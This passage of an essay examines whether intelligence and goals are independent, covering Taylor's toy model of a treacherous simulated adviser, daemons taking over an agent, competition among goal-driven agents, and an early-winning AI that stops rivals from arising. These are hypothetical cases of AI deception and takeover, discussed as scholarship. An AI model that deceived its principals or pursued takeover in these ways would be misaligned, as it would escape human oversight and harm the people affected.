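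The AI researcher Jessica Taylor examined why an agent would rely on a part with different aims. Her *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* describes a toy model in which an agent has to choose a rocket design, written as a string of bits. The rocket works only if the design's hash starts with 100 zeros, and it secretly serves somebody else if the design's first bit is 1. The agent can check a hash but can't find a working design, though it can simulate an adviser who knows one loyal design and one treacherous one. The adviser reveals only the treacherous design, and the agent accepts it because it wants a working rocket even more than a loyal one.

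If the agent could read everything its adviser knew, it would choose the loyal design. Taylor concludes that orthogonality would fail in an interesting way if simulating agents with other values were the most efficient way to learn certain facts and there were no way to extract them directly. It is an open question whether any facts outside the toy model meet both conditions.

Controlling daemons could also take a larger share of an agent's resources as the agent grows. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, Taylor compares a large agent to human society. The world might spend 10 per cent more on security to stop nations taking over, each nation 10 per cent more to stop its cities, and each city 10 per cent more to stop individuals. If security takes a tenth of the resources that reach each level, five levels leave 59 per cent of the original resources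 for useful work, and twenty leave 12 per cent. Larger agents would probably have more levels and so lose a larger share.

Taylor doubts that this overhead puts any particular goal at a disadvantage, because daemons have the same problem. A cancer that took over a whale would need to find food and suppress cancers of its own. Any mind able to do what whales do has to spend resources on protection against cancer, whatever its goals are.

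Christiano replied that some agents might not need the protection. An agent with values typical of daemons loses when its own parts take over, but on average it gains as much from taking over others, so it can accept takeovers. An agent with human values gets no such compensation and has to keep spending resources on protection. If the resources needed for security also grow with the logarithm of an agent's complexity, Christiano thinks orthogonality is probably false, and he calls this the most likely way for it to fail. He still considers it quite unlikely that security would take enough resources to cause an unrecoverable problem today.

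The alien test weakens this objection. A hireling that didn't mind its parts taking over would still have to stop them from neglecting the paperclips, or it would earn nothing, so it could save only the effort of protecting its own values. Another reader doubted that a well-built mind would have serious daemons, since the brain's visual system never seems to try to take over.

### The obliqueness thesis

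Taylor later developed the broader obliqueness thesis, which holds that becoming more intelligent tends to change an agent's values without fully determining them. The thesis denies that minds divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay the same. It also denies that all intelligent agents end up with the same goal. Taylor's rough guess is that values and intelligence are 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would be orthogonal, and a reader guessed 60. Taylor admits that nobody has defined what the angle measures.

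One of Taylor's arguments, based on bounded rationality, is that agents of low intelligence won't have perfectly consistent beliefs and preferences, because these take too much computation in a complex world. Highly intelligent agents should come close to having them, because inconsistency leaves an agent open to exploitation. If you prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, someone can keep charging you a penny to swap your drink for one you prefer, taking £100 in 10,000 swaps. Taylor concludes that some values go more naturally with low intelligence and others with high intelligence, and that this contradicts strong orthogonality.

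The premises are plausible, but they restrict the form of an agent's preferences more than their content. Wanting paperclips is as consistent as wanting staples or happy people. An agent with circular preferences does have total losses that grow with every trade, but its preferences don't give each outcome a consistent score, so it has no utility function for an alien to pay for. Yudkowsky said in the comments on Arbital that every argument he knew of that depends on orthogonality still works without circular preferences.

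The commenter who raised the example worried that other restrictions might follow. He wrote that arguing that a suitable mind must exist because there are so many possible minds is like arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers. This is a good reason to distrust arguments from the number of possible minds, but it doesn't show which consistent goals, if any, a capable mind can't have.

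Taylor also argues that beliefs and values are interchangeable. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is one third. Taking an umbrella gives her a utility of 7 in any weather, while going without gives her 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Going without therefore has an expected utility of 6.67, so she takes the umbrella. Ben thinks the chance of rain is one half, but everything matters half as much to him when it rains. His expected utilities are 5.25 with the umbrella and 5 without, exactly three quarters of Ann's. The same proportion would hold for any other choice they faced, so they would always prefer the same options, and we can't tell from their behaviour whether they differ in beliefs, values or both. Taylor argues that since strong orthogonality is unlikely to hold for beliefs, it is unlikely to hold for values either.

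But Ann and Ben will react differently to evidence. If they keep weather records and find that it rains one day in three, Ann will go on carrying her umbrella. Ben's expected utilities will become 5.83 with the umbrella and 6.67 without it, so he will leave it at home. Experience can correct Ben's belief about how often it rains, but it doesn't correct how much rain matters to Ann in the same way. Arbital makes a related point that believing 2 + 2 = 5 would spoil an agent's plans, whereas a taste for paperclips wouldn't.

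Taylor anticipates this reply and considers the duality argument weaker than the one from bounded rationality. It is more convincing for beliefs that no evidence can settle, such as views on unprovable mathematical statements. Taylor's model is *logical induction*, an algorithm that sets probabilities for mathematical statements by running a betting market among programs. Its probabilities for unprovable statements resemble values because they depend partly on how the market starts out, but they also resemble beliefs because they shift as the algorithm adjusts them for consistency with everything else. Even so, both arguments are about whether values stay fixed or can be separated from beliefs, and neither identifies a consistent goal that makes an agent less efficient.

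### When an agent's concepts change

Taylor's argument from *ontology*, an agent's account of what exists, comes closer to showing that some goals make an agent less efficient. Intelligent agents replace their ontologies with more accurate ones. An agent states its goal in terms of its ontology, so replacing the ontology can leave the goal without a clear meaning. Someone who values the soul and then learns neuroscience has this problem, and a paperclip maximiser may have it if its best physics no longer includes solid objects.

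*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes that the agent find a function $\phi$ from states in the new ontology to states in the old one. The agent then gives each new state $s$ the score $U(\phi(s))$, where $U$ is its original utility function. Because the match may be imperfect, $\phi$ can return probabilities. If a half-straightened wire corresponds to "paperclip" with probability 0.7 and to "scrap" with probability 0.3, it is worth 0.7 of a paperclip. The agent chooses $\phi$ to make the two models' predictions about its sensory input as similar as possible.

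Taylor finds this solution unsatisfying and suspects that any other would be too. A new theory in physics doesn't just add detail to the old one, so fitting the two together involves some distortion. An agent could look for the translation that distorts least, but it would first have to choose a measure of distortion, and rationality alone doesn't seem to determine one.

For some concepts, though, a translation always exists. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different concepts. A concept is sure to translate if it can be worked out from each part of the observations and accounts for everything the parts have in common. For example, you can work out the temperature of a gas from any large chunk of it, and once you know the temperature, looking at the molecules in one chunk doesn't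 help you predict those in a distant chunk. Any other model that accounts for what the chunks share must contain enough information to determine the temperature.

A factory's paperclip design probably comes close to meeting these conditions. You can learn the design from a single clip, and once you know it, a scratch on one clip gives you no information about the next. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the guarantee still holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately. They also prove that no other concepts have this guarantee, so goals built on less natural concepts may be lost when an agent's understanding improves. The theorem is about information rather than computation, so a concept may still be slow to calculate from a model that contains everything needed to determine it.

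The agent has to work out a new translation of its goal only once per change of ontology, so this takes a smaller share of its computing the longer it keeps the new concepts. Using the translation might take a constant share. That share would grow only if each new translation were harder to use than the last, and nobody has shown that this happens. An agent paid by an alien to make paperclips would have to do the same computing, since it also has to know which arrangements of quantum fields the alien will accept. If some of the goal's meaning gets lost in translation, the agent ends up with a different goal, but that doesn't in itself make it less capable.

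### Whether competition would act on small costs

A goal that needed no translation, such as gaining energy or becoming more intelligent, would still have a slight advantage over making paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, argues that this advantage would decide which agents survive. Its author accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but expects the maximiser to lose a ruthless competition to agents that value intelligence itself. The maximiser would have to preserve the concept of a paperclip through every scientific revolution, refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals that pursue power more directly.

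The author agrees with Yudkowsky that a paperclip maximiser can do science for the sake of paperclips, but replies that this doesn't show which motives would last under reflection and competition. Critics answered that strong orthogonality is about what someone could build, not which goals competition favours, and that everyone agrees competition makes some goals likelier to emerge than others. Their answer is a fair defence of the thesis, but it doesn't settle whether paperclip maximisers would be common.

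It is also doubtful that competition would favour a love of intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so competition can favour agents that think no more than they need to. One reader cited ants, which thrive by fitting their surroundings, and suggested that many small, fast-changing AI systems might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that the resources generality requires may determine whether the future contains a few general systems or many specialised ones.

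The effect of a small loss of efficiency depends on how it accumulates. Suppose two equally large groups of agents reinvest everything they earn, and one grows by 10 per cent a year and the other by 9.5 per cent. The slower group's share of the total falls to 39 per cent after 100 years and to 1 per cent after 1,000. But keeping a goal could slow an agent far less than that. If the instructions for making paperclips slowed a space probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over 10 billion light years. The expansion of the universe also puts distant galaxies out of reach, so a race to colonise space can't go on long enough for every tiny difference to become decisive.

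The paperclip maximiser can also copy its rivals and start making paperclips only after the race. The *strategy-stealing assumption* is that agents with good values can always do this, and so have no inherent disadvantage. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes several ways the assumption could fail. Agents that want only to consume resources as fast as possible, which Carlsmith calls locusts, might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. A paperclip maximiser that did the same would have nothing left to make paperclips from. Other agents might save resources by not caring whether their values drift, or by being willing to lie and steal.

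Carlsmith distinguishes these disadvantages, which come from what an agent values, from the difficulty of giving an AI system good values. The disadvantages could matter a great deal for the future, but they don't make an agent worse at pursuing its own goal. The paperclip maximiser loses the race because it keeps some resources for paperclips. If the alien rewarded it only for speed, it could burn galaxies as fast as the locusts do.

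### Whether an early winner would escape

Competition can't remove a goal if one agent with that goal wins early and prevents any rivals from arising. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* treats this as the strongest objection to its argument, and replies that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict. In the later discussion, the author compared such an agent to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time and then declined.

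This shows that the winner would still need intelligence, but it could value intelligence purely as a means, as Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser does. Empires also had trouble passing on their aims because each generation had to teach the next, whereas a machine can copy its goal exactly. Suppose a goal takes a million bits and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing during copying. A single copy will contain one error on average. If the machine makes five copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, the chance of any error in the whole goal is about one in 100 billion. Each further pair of copies makes an error far less likely, so the share of resources needed to protect the goal shrinks as the agent grows.

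Error correction can preserve a goal only if the goal is a separate string of bits. The essay argues that a learned goal is part of an agent's concepts and its picture of itself, which change as it learns. A machine could preserve every bit of an old network and still be unsure how its goal applied to new concepts. This is the same translation problem as before, and an early winner would have more time than anyone else to work on it.

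The author also finds it hard to believe that an agent clever enough to conquer the world would never notice that its goal was an accident of training. A critic replied that it would notice and not care, just as people go on loving their children while knowing that evolution gave them that love. The essay names evidence that would count against its view, such as capable models that keep their literal training targets when their concepts change, or self-modifying systems that protect arbitrary goals. Such evidence would help show which goals last, but a test of strong orthogonality would also have to measure how much efficiency an agent loses by keeping them.

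### The missing lower bound

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have proved that even one consistent goal necessarily makes an agent that holds it less efficient. A proof would have to show that the best possible agent that holds the goal must use more resources than the best possible agent hired to pursue it. The lower bounds in earlier sections apply to the resources needed to achieve goals, learn to achieve them or convey them.

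Two papers from August 2026 address related questions but don't answer this one. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) proves lower bounds on the resources needed to reach a goal by repeatedly calling an AI system. If the goal is $L$ steps away and each call has an independent probability $q$ of advancing one step, the expected number of calls is $L/q$. A goal 20 steps away with $q = 0.5$ takes 40 calls on average, or 40,000 tokens at 1,000 tokens a call. An agent that was merely paid to reach the goal would need the same number of calls, so the difficulty comes from the task rather than from holding the goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the separation of intelligence from values, arguing that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, but it doesn't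 imply that a designed agent with some other goal must be less efficient.

There is no proof that the loss of efficiency is always small, either. Arbital cites work on *tiling agents*, mathematical models of agents that can inspect and rewrite themselves while keeping their goals. The models allow a free choice of utility function, which suggests that self-knowledge doesn't favour any particular goal. But as of early 2017, the most advanced of them needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they reasoned about. For a size of 10, $2^{2^{10}}$ is about $10^{308}$ steps. Christiano pointed out that models of unbounded agents provide no evidence about efficiency, so this work can't rule out a 5 per cent difference in efficiency between goals in machines that someone could build.
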